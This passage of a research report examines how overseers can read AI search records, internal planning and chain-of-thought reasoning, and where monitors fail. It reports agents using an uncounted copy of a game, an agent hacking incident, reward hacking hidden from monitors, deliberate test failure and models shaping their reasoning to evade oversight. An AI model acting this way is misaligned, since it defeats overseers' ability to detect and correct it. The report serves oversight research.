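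Because the result is ordinary code, a programmer can see what it does. The most consistent of the five searches explores 25% more in games with hidden information, and slightly more when there are many legal moves. The reason it plays well is harder to explain. The researchers removed its four main changes one at a time, and in games played without neural networks, some removals improved play and others worsened it. An overseer could therefore predict what each line will do without knowing why this combination beat the alternatives.

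### Agents that write tools while they play

In both of these systems, the language model finishes its work before the match, so an overseer can inspect the program before it makes a move. Astra wrote its programs during play. ARC Prize reports that Astra built a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, models of the game, search algorithms and planners. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a maze solver, then a program for the combat rules and one for moving patrols. Another program, `sync_state.py`, compared predictions with what the game showed. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox.

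Astra was using a harness from Duke University, described in *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The harness records every action and the resulting board in a log, which the agent can search with code. Agents often build a simulator, although the harness does not require it. In a game about moving two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predict the next position and used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 actions. The model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In another game, Claude Fable 5 replayed its recorded actions through its own simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule.

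Other developers build such checks into their systems. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several such systems, with scores of 78% to 100% on the public games. Retrodict requires the agent's rules to reproduce the recorded history before the agent can take more actions. OPINE-World has one agent play while another rewrites the simulator and tries to make it fail. In Tycho, the main model can have a second agent build and test a simulator for planning.

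Rodionov tested how much these requirements help by running four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games. The first had to describe the rules in text. The second also had to maintain an executable simulator, and the third received regular instructions to simplify it. The fourth also received checking programs, and its simulator had to reproduce every cell of every recorded screen. The table gives the average scores.

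| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Simulator | Simplified simulator | Checked simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The checked simulator came first every time, but a simulator without checks was often no better than the text version. A stronger model usually made more difference than any of these requirements. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level, and the checked version scored only three points higher while using more than three times as many tokens, weighted by price. Each version played each game only once, so chance may explain some of the small differences.

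The agents in the text version could also run code, and they may have written short scripts to search for a move and then discarded them. An overseer who reads only the final notes could not tell such an agent from one that reasons purely in text. The harness would have to save every script and its output to show where the search happened.

Checking also has limits as a safeguard. A simulator can reproduce all past events correctly and still be wrong about a new situation. In Rodionov's experiment, the agent had instructions to run the checks, but nothing forced it to. Rodionov also reports that in an earlier setup, an agent apparently started a second copy of the real game to use as a simulator, where its actions did not count. The later setup blocks this, but the episode shows that an overseer has to know which simulator an agent is searching in, as well as what the search found.

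### Search inside a network

A network can also learn to plan without anyone writing a search procedure for it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside DRC while it played Sokoban. They used probes, which are small models trained to read specific information from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets.

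As the network computed, it extended the routes several at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps at the start, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers changed the network's internal numbers to represent a longer walking route than the agent would normally take. At the most responsive layer, the agent followed the longer route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% when the changes were random. A similar change to a box's planned route worked in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the plans help determine the moves, at least in the small levels designed for the test.

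The chess evidence comes from Leela's network running without its tree search. The network receives a position and gives a probability for each move after a single pass through 15 layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because such puzzles probably require looking ahead.

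The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced one square's numbers with those from a slightly different position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large when they replaced the numbers for the square where the player's following move would end. At one layer, the average effect was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe also predicted that following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

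These tests show that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position.

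Even when the network has worked out the right move, it may play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 puzzles in which the solution appeared in a middle layer but not in the final output. The usual signs of look-ahead were present, but the later layers favoured safer moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result for the correct move than for the move it chose. When the researchers weakened its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of them. An overseer who predicted the original network's move from the plan in its middle layers would have been wrong in all of these puzzles.

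All these researchers had advantages that an overseer may not have. The networks' internal numbers corresponded to squares on a board, and in chess the researchers also knew the best line of play in advance. Jenner and colleagues caution that their results don't support immediate conclusions about language models, whose plans may involve things that have no fixed place on a grid.

A single agent can also combine two of the five arrangements. Leela, for example, normally plays with a tree search around its network. Any look-ahead inside the network appears in the search record only as a prior or a value, so the engine can look further ahead than the record shows.

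## What can an overseer learn from the record of a search?

The main argument for using search in oversight is that the program computes its move from the numbers in its search record. OLETS, for example, plays the action with the most visits, so an overseer can work out its move from the visit counts without watching the game. The counts exist before the program moves, so they cannot be an after-the-fact justification. A chain of thought gives no such assurance, because a language model can write a plausible reason that did not determine its answer.

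Some programs add a random draw at the end. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give MuZero's rule for the probability of playing action $a$:

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of visits to action $a$, the sum covers all available actions, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. If three actions have 60, 30 and 10 visits, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 0.5 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The overseer can calculate these probabilities from the log, but also needs the random number to reconstruct the move.

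The argument also holds only if the log is complete. YOLOBOT discards some actions without searching them further, such as those that would take the player off the edge of the level. If the log doesn't record this, an overseer can see that an action has no visits but not why.

In a program with a trained network, the search may have little effect on the choice. PUCT favours actions with a high prior, so the search tends to visit the actions the network already rated highly. An earlier study by Hamrick and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that in most domains MuZero's network played about as well without any search at the time of the move. Search did help substantially in the three environments that He and colleagues tested. An overseer can check whether the search is affecting the choice by logging the priors next to the final visit counts and measuring how often the search selects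 an action other than the one with the highest prior.

### The size of the record

In practice, an overseer works from a summary of a search because the full record is too long to read. The programs that Perez-Liebana and Gaina compared on 100 games used 900 simulator steps per decision. At that rate, a game of 1,000 moves produces a record of 900,000 simulated steps, which would take 250 hours to read at one step per second.

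Bravi, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2018), in *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing*, propose keeping a short record of each decision. The program logs the action it chose, the share of the search it spent on each action, the value it gave each action, and how much of its budget it used. It also logs its convergence, which is the share of the budget it had used when its top-ranked action last changed. The choice was easier for a program that settled after a quarter of its budget than for one that was still switching at the end.

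This summary shows which alternatives the program considered and how close the decision was. It leaves out the possible futures the values were based on, so the overseer has to go back to the search tree to see them. Neither the summary nor the tree shows why the evaluation function gave a state the value it did.

### Cluneplayer's lost final

That last gap is easy to close when people wrote the evaluation function. For example, Cluneplayer lost the 2006 final because of a badly chosen weight. Genesereth and Björnsson report that the program put a heavy weight on limiting its opponent's moves, which often makes sense because a player with few options is usually in trouble. But the game was a variant of checkers with forced captures, and the best way Cluneplayer could find to restrict its opponent was to offer a piece. It kept sacrificing pieces, usually with no chance of capturing one in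 return.

Suppose the evaluation adds one point for each piece the program is ahead and subtracts one for each legal move the opponent has. A quiet move that keeps the pieces level and leaves the opponent eight moves scores −8. A sacrifice that costs one piece and leaves the opponent only one legal move, a forced capture, scores −2. If the log contains only these totals, the overseer learns only that the sacrifice scored better. If it lists the two terms separately, the overseer can see that the sacrifice scored better only because it left the opponent fewer moves.

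Such a log doesn't show that the sacrifice was a mistake, because the search correctly found the move with the highest value. To recognize the mistake, the overseer has to know that losing pieces is bad in checkers. In another version of checkers, the player who loses all their pieces wins, so the same entries would describe good play. If the game is new, the overseer may know no more about good play than the program does.

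### Values from a network

AlphaZero's evaluation has no separate terms to list, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's internal numbers, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. However, such concepts may be clearest in the layers furthest from the decision. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play.

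Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from the search record, comparing the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had examined and rated lower. At each step $t$ of a line, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers, $z_t$. The researchers looked for a direction $v$, using as few of those numbers as possible, for which

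$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step, where the plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a rejected one. If the preferred line has more of something all the way along, that something may be the reason for the preference. When the purpose of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

The researchers then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates were left. The filters selected for new and useful ideas, so an overseer looking for any reason at all should not expect the same success rate.

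Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% on the first set of puzzles to 47% on the second. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The score may have risen because the second set was easier, or because the players had just learned to look for surprising moves.

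One puzzle shows how much a complete line of play can leave unexplained. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5, waits for Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats to e3 anyway. A few moves later White gives up its queen. The sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened the position around Black's king, and White would be lost without that weakness. The search's preferred line contains this whole plan, and a player of the grandmaster's strength can follow it once it is on the board. But the method produces no written description of the concept, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be obvious what their two example positions have in common.

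An overseer using this method would therefore get a set of example positions and need experts to work out what they mean. An unseen game would have no such experts, unlike chess, which people have studied for centuries.

### When the simulator is learned too

AlphaZero's record at least consists of real chess positions, but MuZero's simulated states are lists of learned numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls MuZero's model "value-equivalent", meaning it should lead to the right values.

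He and colleagues tested whether it leads to the right values. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave. The predictions were almost exact a step or two ahead, but the errors grew with every further step and were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

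One of the main uses of a search record is to check what would have happened after a rejected action. The log contains a value for that action, but the model was trained less on such actions, so the value is less reliable. Rerunning the search with different preferences has the same problem. He et al. replaced the learned priors with equal ones, so that the search could explore the learned model without guidance, and estimated values by random play in the model instead of with the network. The search failed completely in two of the three environments. It worked to some extent in the third, but much less well than an unguided search in the real simulator.

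In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make the simulated states visible by training MuZero together with a decoder, a second network that turns the internal numbers back into a picture of the game. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few simulated moves but blurry after 20. The decoded pictures were worse for Atari games. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoded picture of the current screen, before the model had simulated anything.

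When the ball is missing from a decoded picture, an overseer cannot tell from the picture alone whether MuZero does not represent the ball or the decoder fails to find it. The decoder was also less accurate on positions from early in training, which the final network no longer encountered in its own play. The pictures would therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an overseer would find them most useful.

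The decoder did little harm to playing strength. The Go and Gomoku programs played slightly better with it, and the Atari results were mixed. Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero plays well despite its inaccurate model because the search corrects for many of the model's errors, although very large searches can make its play worse. A wrong picture deep in the tree therefore doesn't prove that the move was bad.

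### Predicting wins from search statistics

If nobody can read 900,000 steps, a program might monitor them. Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe a test of this idea that they ran with Simon Lucas. They wanted to predict whether an agent would win, using only general measurements of its play, so that the same monitor would work in any game.

They recorded 12 features at every step of the same runs of 14 agents on 100 games. Three were the current score, the number of times it had risen and the number of times it had fallen. Others tracked the search, such as how long it took to settle on an action and whether the best value it had found was rising. Two more, "success" and "danger", measured how fast the numbers of winning and losing states found by the search were growing.

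The rest described how evenly something was spread over the actions, such as the agent's attention or the losses it had found. For this the researchers used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share belonging to action $i$. If a search divides its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three actions, the entropy is 1.30. An even split gives 1.58, the maximum for three actions.

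The researchers trained a classifier called AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, on 80 of the games and tested it on the other 20. They compared it with a one-line rule that predicts a win if the score has gone up more often than down. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted wins that are real) with recall (the share of real wins that the monitor predicts):

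$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier scored 0.99 on data from complete games, and the simple rule scored 0.59. The researchers then trained separate models on the first 30%, middle 40% and last 30% of each game, and had each model make a prediction every 100 steps during play. The table gives their F1 scores in this live test.

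| Monitor | Early in the game | Middle | Late | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-game model | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Middle-game model | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Late-game model | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Simple rule | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The best model scored 0.53 overall, slightly better than the rule's 0.45. The late-game model scored 0.99 on recorded data from the last part of the test games, but only 0.09 live.

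The drop most likely occurred because the end of a game reveals the result. By then the score is nearly final, and the search has found many winning or losing states a few moves ahead. The score and the "success" feature were also the two most important features in the classifier trained on complete games. During live play, the monitor has to predict the result before these signs appear. The late-game model had apparently learned to predict a loss whenever they were absent. Early in the game, it was right 73% of the time but had an F1 score of 0.01, because the agents lost about three-quarters of their games and it predicted almost no wins.

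During live monitoring, the game's final length is also unknown, so step 300 could be early or late. The first test averaged over wins and losses, whereas the live scores seem to count wins only. This difference explains at most a little of the drop, because the classifier scored 0.98 on wins alone in the first test.

The live results varied widely between games. In *Defem* and *Ghost Buster*, where the agents won about half the time, the F1 scores passed 0.8 by the middle of the game. In *Fireman*, which no agent won, the early-game and middle-game models kept predicting wins. The simple rule did better in games with frequent scoring, such as *Aliens*, and the trained models did better in games like *Frogs*, where the score is a poor measure of progress.

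Models trained on evolutionary and random search worked about as well in *Ghost Buster* when the player was an MCTS agent, so a monitor may not need retraining for every search method. But all these monitors predict whether the agent will succeed, so "danger" means danger to its chances of winning. An agent that was winning by harmful means would show no sign of danger in any of the 12 features.

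### Comparing two searches on the same position

An overseer can also interpret an agent's statistics by comparing them with those of an agent whose habits are known. Bravi and colleagues built a "shadowing agent" that passes every game state to two programs. Only the main program's action affects the game, but the software logs both decisions. Because both programs receive the same states, any difference between their decisions comes from the programs themselves.

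Researchers compared 15 versions of MCTS and three simpler agents on five games, with 700 simulator steps per decision. The versions differed in the formula that guides the search. The full formula combined several terms, such as the distances to the nearest movable object and to other characters, and the researchers removed terms one by one to see how the decisions changed.

In *Brainman*, the player has to push a key into a door to reach the exit. Four versions that rewarded distance from movable objects agreed with one another on about half of their moves, while two random players with four actions would be expected to agree on 25%. The key is the only movable object in the game, so a program that stays away from movable objects cannot win. As with Cluneplayer, the fault was in a term that a person could read.

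The same statistic can have more than one cause. In *Racebet*, the player bets on a camel race by standing on the right colour. At almost every step, one agent kept changing its favourite action until its budget ran out, and it became decisive only near the end of the game. Its moves made no difference until the winner was clear, but an overseer might take the indecision for confusion. In *Zenpuzzle*, the rate of agreement was uninformative. The researchers could tell the agents apart only by comparing how each had divided its whole search among the actions, and they concluded that their set of measurements was not yet sufficient.

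Bravi and colleagues could explain the disagreements because they had written the formulas and could remove terms from them. Two networks would produce the same kinds of log, but they would have no terms for the overseer to remove.

### Harms and purposes outside the log

A search can only record what its forward model represents. Suppose the floor of the right-hand column in the maze from the first section is covered in wet paint, but the simulator contains only the walls and the agent's square. The search will choose the route through the paint, and its log will be identical to the log for a dry floor. Running more simulations would lengthen the log without revealing the paint, and a monitor that predicts success would correctly report that the agent is about to reach the exit.

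A learned model may have the same blind spot for a different reason. MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, so nothing in its training requires it to represent paint that affects none of them. Training with a decoder like Guei and colleagues' makes the model more likely to keep the whole picture, but someone still has to think of looking for paint.

An overseer may also be unable to tell from the log what the evaluation function is for. Bravi and colleagues point out that adding 10 to every result of a search formula changes none of the decisions, because only the ranking matters. For the same reason, two programs with different purposes can behave identically for a long time. In the maze, where the exit is in the top left corner, a program that scores squares by how near they are to the exit and one that scores them by how near they are to the top left corner would give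 every square the same value and leave the same log. An overseer can quickly read the difference if both functions are written as code, but if both are networks, it may become visible only in a maze with its exit somewhere else.

### Explaining a search tree in words

Several researchers have used language models to turn search trees into explanations that a non-specialist can follow. These explanations played no part in choosing the move, and they can be wrong even when the search record is right.

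*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk by having ordinary code look up the facts. The test case is a program that uses MCTS to assign vehicles to passengers who have booked trips. When a user asks about one of the program's decisions, a language model sorts the question into one of 26 types and translates it into a logical statement. The code checks this statement against the search tree, and the language model puts the result into words.

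The researchers wrote 620 questions with reference answers and scored the system with an automatic test of factual consistency. The system scored 72% on the first attempt with a GPT model, compared with 42% for GPT-4o without the logic, but more than a quarter of its explanations still failed. It also depends on question types, formulas and background notes that experts prepared for this one task. Nobody could prepare these in advance for an unseen game.

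*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a search without using formal logic. A language model identifies which position and action a question is about, receives the relevant visit counts, values and risks from the saved tree, and writes an answer. If the search barely explored that action, the system first runs more simulations from that point.

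Those extra simulations are useful, but the program did not use them to make its decision. An answer that relies on them describes what the program would have found if it had looked. An overseer who wants to know why the program acted needs to keep them separate from the original counts, which describe what the program used.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which a player crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. It identified the right action in 15 of them. The researchers also checked whether each answer mentioned the key evidence, and 15 of the 21 passed every check. Mentioning evidence is a weak test, as their published example shows. The user asks why the agent moved left, and the system replies that the agent rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%. A few lines later, the same answer puts the risk at 78.4% for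 moving down and 58.4% for moving left. If the first figure were right, moving down would have been the safer choice. The answer also omits one of the four available actions.

Neither study tested the explanations on users. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed human study is still needed, and An and colleagues report only automatic scores. It is therefore unknown whether people would catch more bad decisions with such explanations than with the visit counts alone, or whether a fluent but wrong explanation would make them catch fewer.

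## What can an overseer learn from a model's written reasoning?

When a language model explains a search tree, the search has already chosen the move. By contrast, a model writes a chain of thought before its answer and uses it while working the answer out. The model produces text in short pieces called tokens, each of which takes one forward pass (a single run through the network's layers). Most designs have a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can work out in one pass. For a longer calculation, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in later passes.

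A hard enough task may therefore require the model to write out part of its reasoning. The model can also write about anything else it can put into words, such as a goal, a doubt about a rule or a suspicion that someone is testing it. The visit counts and averages in OLETS cannot represent any of these.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from rival AI companies, research groups and the British government proposed that overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They acknowledge that this will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known method does, and want developers to use it alongside those methods. They also warn that overseers may not always be able to monitor models this way.

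Researchers have used chain-of-thought monitoring to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, according to *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It has also provided evidence about whether models know they are being tested. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and calls it arguably the most significant acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

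The main objection is that the text may not reflect what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) welcomed written reasoning as a "boon" for safety researchers, but also examined whether it was faithful. Davies and Bearman list three ways in which it can fail to be:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by adding a clue to the question and checking whether the text admits to using it.
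- The model needs the extra forward passes, but its words do not describe what it does in them. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answer gets worse.
- The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader cannot see. Researchers test for this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning and checking whether performance drops.

### A score for what the text leaves out

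Guan and colleagues defined monitorability and its three types of property (outcome, process and influence). Influence is the reason a model acted as it did, and it matters most when the output looks harmless. For example, when a model deliberately fails a test of dangerous abilities, its wrong answers do no damage, but its reason for giving them is alarming.

Nobody can observe an influence directly, so researchers estimate it by comparing the model's answers with and without a particular detail. If the model reaches a chosen answer at a rate of $p_1$ with the detail and $p_0$ without it, the detail must have mattered in at least this share of those answers:

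$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

A monitorable text should mention the detail's influence at least that often. If $m$ is the share of those answers whose text does so, the score is

$$M = \min\left(1, \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

In an invented example, a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 50 of 100 attempts when the file gives the patient's age, and in 40 of 100 when it does not. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers therefore depended on the age, so $R$ is 0.2. If the reasoning presents age as a factor in only 2 of the 50, $m$ is 0.04 and the score is 0.2. If it does so in 10 or more, the score is 1.

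A score of 1 does not prove that the text is complete, because age may also have influenced some of the other 40 answers. A model would also score 1 if its reasoning listed every detail as important. Guan and colleagues therefore also measure how often a monitor correctly reports that there was no influence. Bürger and colleagues omit this measure because their experiments cannot usually establish that a detail had no effect. An overseer often has to judge a single decision, but the score describes only a model's general behavior, and such an experiment cannot identify which of the 50 answers depended on age.

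### When a necessary text omits a cause

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known failures came from tasks the model could have done without writing anything. On such tasks, the text can be a justification for an answer the model already has. They argued that the text becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach its answer.

Bürger and colleagues consider this division too coarse. They distinguish four levels of necessity, each including the requirements of the levels before it.

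| Level | Requirement | Example with the patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The diagnosis is easy, and the model could give it at once |
| 1 | The model needs the text to reach its answer | It writes out a conversion of laboratory units, then takes age into account in a single pass |
| 2 | The detail cannot take effect separately from the text | Age slightly shifts many of the steps the model writes |
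| 3.*m* | The model needs at least *m* passes in a row devoted mainly to the detail | The model has to work through what the patient's age implies |

They tested the second and third of these levels on files of patients with one of ten thyroid conditions, described by 22 details. They first made the model answer without reasoning and kept only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of being right. They then generated up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of a case. A second language model judged whether each chain used the detail, only repeated it or left it out. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 93 to 95% of a sample.

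The main results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The patient's sex influenced its answers, but its reasoning almost never mentioned this. The same was true of a field in the file labelled "query on thyroxine", which influenced at least 24% of the model's correct answers. Both details scored close to zero. In a second set of medical cases, the reasoning also failed to report the influence of sex and age.

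The researchers then checked whether the model considered these details only at the end. They took chains it had written without the detail and found the point where its preferred answer stopped changing. At that point, they added the detail to the question but left the existing reasoning, and the model's internal numbers for it, unchanged. Sex now had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine field 14%. Most of the influence must therefore work through the written reasoning, although a reader would not find it there. The detail may change which steps the model writes without appearing as a step itself.

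This result may not carry over to harmful behaviour in the strongest models, because there is nothing sinister about using a patient's sex in a diagnosis and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues also expect text to become monitorable when a property needs a long enough run of dedicated passes. They think this was probably true of the experiments by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, in which monitors did almost perfectly. If so, an overseer has a better chance of finding a complicated plan in the text than a slight bias. In the maze, a model that had to work out a long detour past a guard would probably write about the guard, but an arrow painted on the floor could sway its choice without the model mentioning it.

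### Checking an argument without the answer

Faithful written reasoning helps only if the monitor can judge it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight language models check 237 solutions to hard physics questions for mistakes. Three leading models had written the solutions and made the mistakes themselves. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions. Another 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. These most closely resemble an agent that gets an acceptable result in an unacceptable way.

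The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing would give 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 when given only the question and the solution, and 0.796 when also given the correct answer.

The improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the monitors caught 30 percentage points more of the errors. On the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, the researchers found no evidence that knowing the answer helped. They then gave seven of the monitors a solution's own wrong answer and told them it was correct. The monitors flagged 39 percentage points fewer of these faulty solutions than they did without an answer. When the answer presented as correct contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed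 a step in the middle of an error-free argument.

An overseer watching an agent play an unseen game has no answer key, so 0.637 is the more relevant figure. It is an average over weak and strong monitors, and finding a subtle physics error is probably harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat. Physicists also struggle with the task. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on which step contained it.

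### Google's accidental penalty

If a monitor can find shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, a developer may be tempted to punish the model for them during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts also apply to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

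During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of solutions that usually go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the mentions would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned more reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time and earns one point when it does, for an average of 0.6. A shortcut always earns the point, but the model loses half a point if its text discusses the shortcut. Using the shortcut and discussing it earns 0.5, less than honest work, as the developer intended. Using it without discussing it earns the full point, so training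 strengthens that behavior most, even if the model has no aim of deceiving anyone.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from one small run. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier research in which training a model against a monitor similarly produced reasoning that evaded the monitor. Google gives its accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

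### Models that need less text

Guan and colleagues name several other developments that could make reasoning harder to monitor, including training that rewards brevity, larger models that rely less on text, and new designs that don't use text at all. By late 2026, larger models apparently did rely less on text. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning.

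*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's account of its tests. One monitor sees only the task and the chain of thought, and OpenAI measures what share of the model's misbehaviour it catches. This share was lower for Astra than for earlier models, which means that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of its misbehaviour. Other monitors see the actions, either alone or with the chain of thought, and comparing their results shows how much the chain of thought adds.

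Press reports attribute this to a "looped transformer", a network that runs its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the reports. Such a design would resemble DRC, the Sokoban network that plays better when given more internal steps. It would also reduce the model's need to write down intermediate results.

The change divided signatories of the 2025 paper. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". Google found its own Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, but its reasoning still legible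 and informative.

Developers also measure how well a model can control what its reasoning reveals when it knows that someone is watching. A model with this ability might not use it, but would probably need it to mislead a monitor deliberately. Davies and Bearman report that Astra is substantially better at this than OpenAI's previous models, and that Anthropic found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Google found that Argon was no better at it than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. That is weak reassurance, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model, according to Cheng.

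A model's written text may be hard to read even when an overseer has access to it. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra kept its notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. ARC Prize gives the example "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. Someone who watches the replay can work out what the notes mean. They are unusually precise, but they give the plan without the reasons for it. When OpenAI published excerpts from the reasoning of misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals.

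### Who can read the reasoning

The people who test or use a model often cannot see its original reasoning. ARC Prize's testers could not see Astra's in its near-perfect runs. According to Google Cloud's documentation, requests to some Gemini models fail, even at the lowest thinking level, unless the program sends back "thought signatures". These signatures let the model continue its earlier reasoning, but developers cannot read them.

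Companies withhold raw reasoning mainly because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. However, several companies let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the raw reasoning of their internal models for a risk assessment in early 2026. Google says it may share such reasoning when a particular safety question justifies it.

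Everyone else may get a summary or nothing. Summarizing is another step at which a relevant sentence can be lost, and a reader without the original cannot check for this. How useful a summary is also depends on the reader. Yeadon and colleagues cite a study in which summaries and full reasoning both helped monitors predict whether an answer was correct, but the size of the benefit varied greatly with the monitor's strength and whether it could see the question.

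### Comparing the text with a search record

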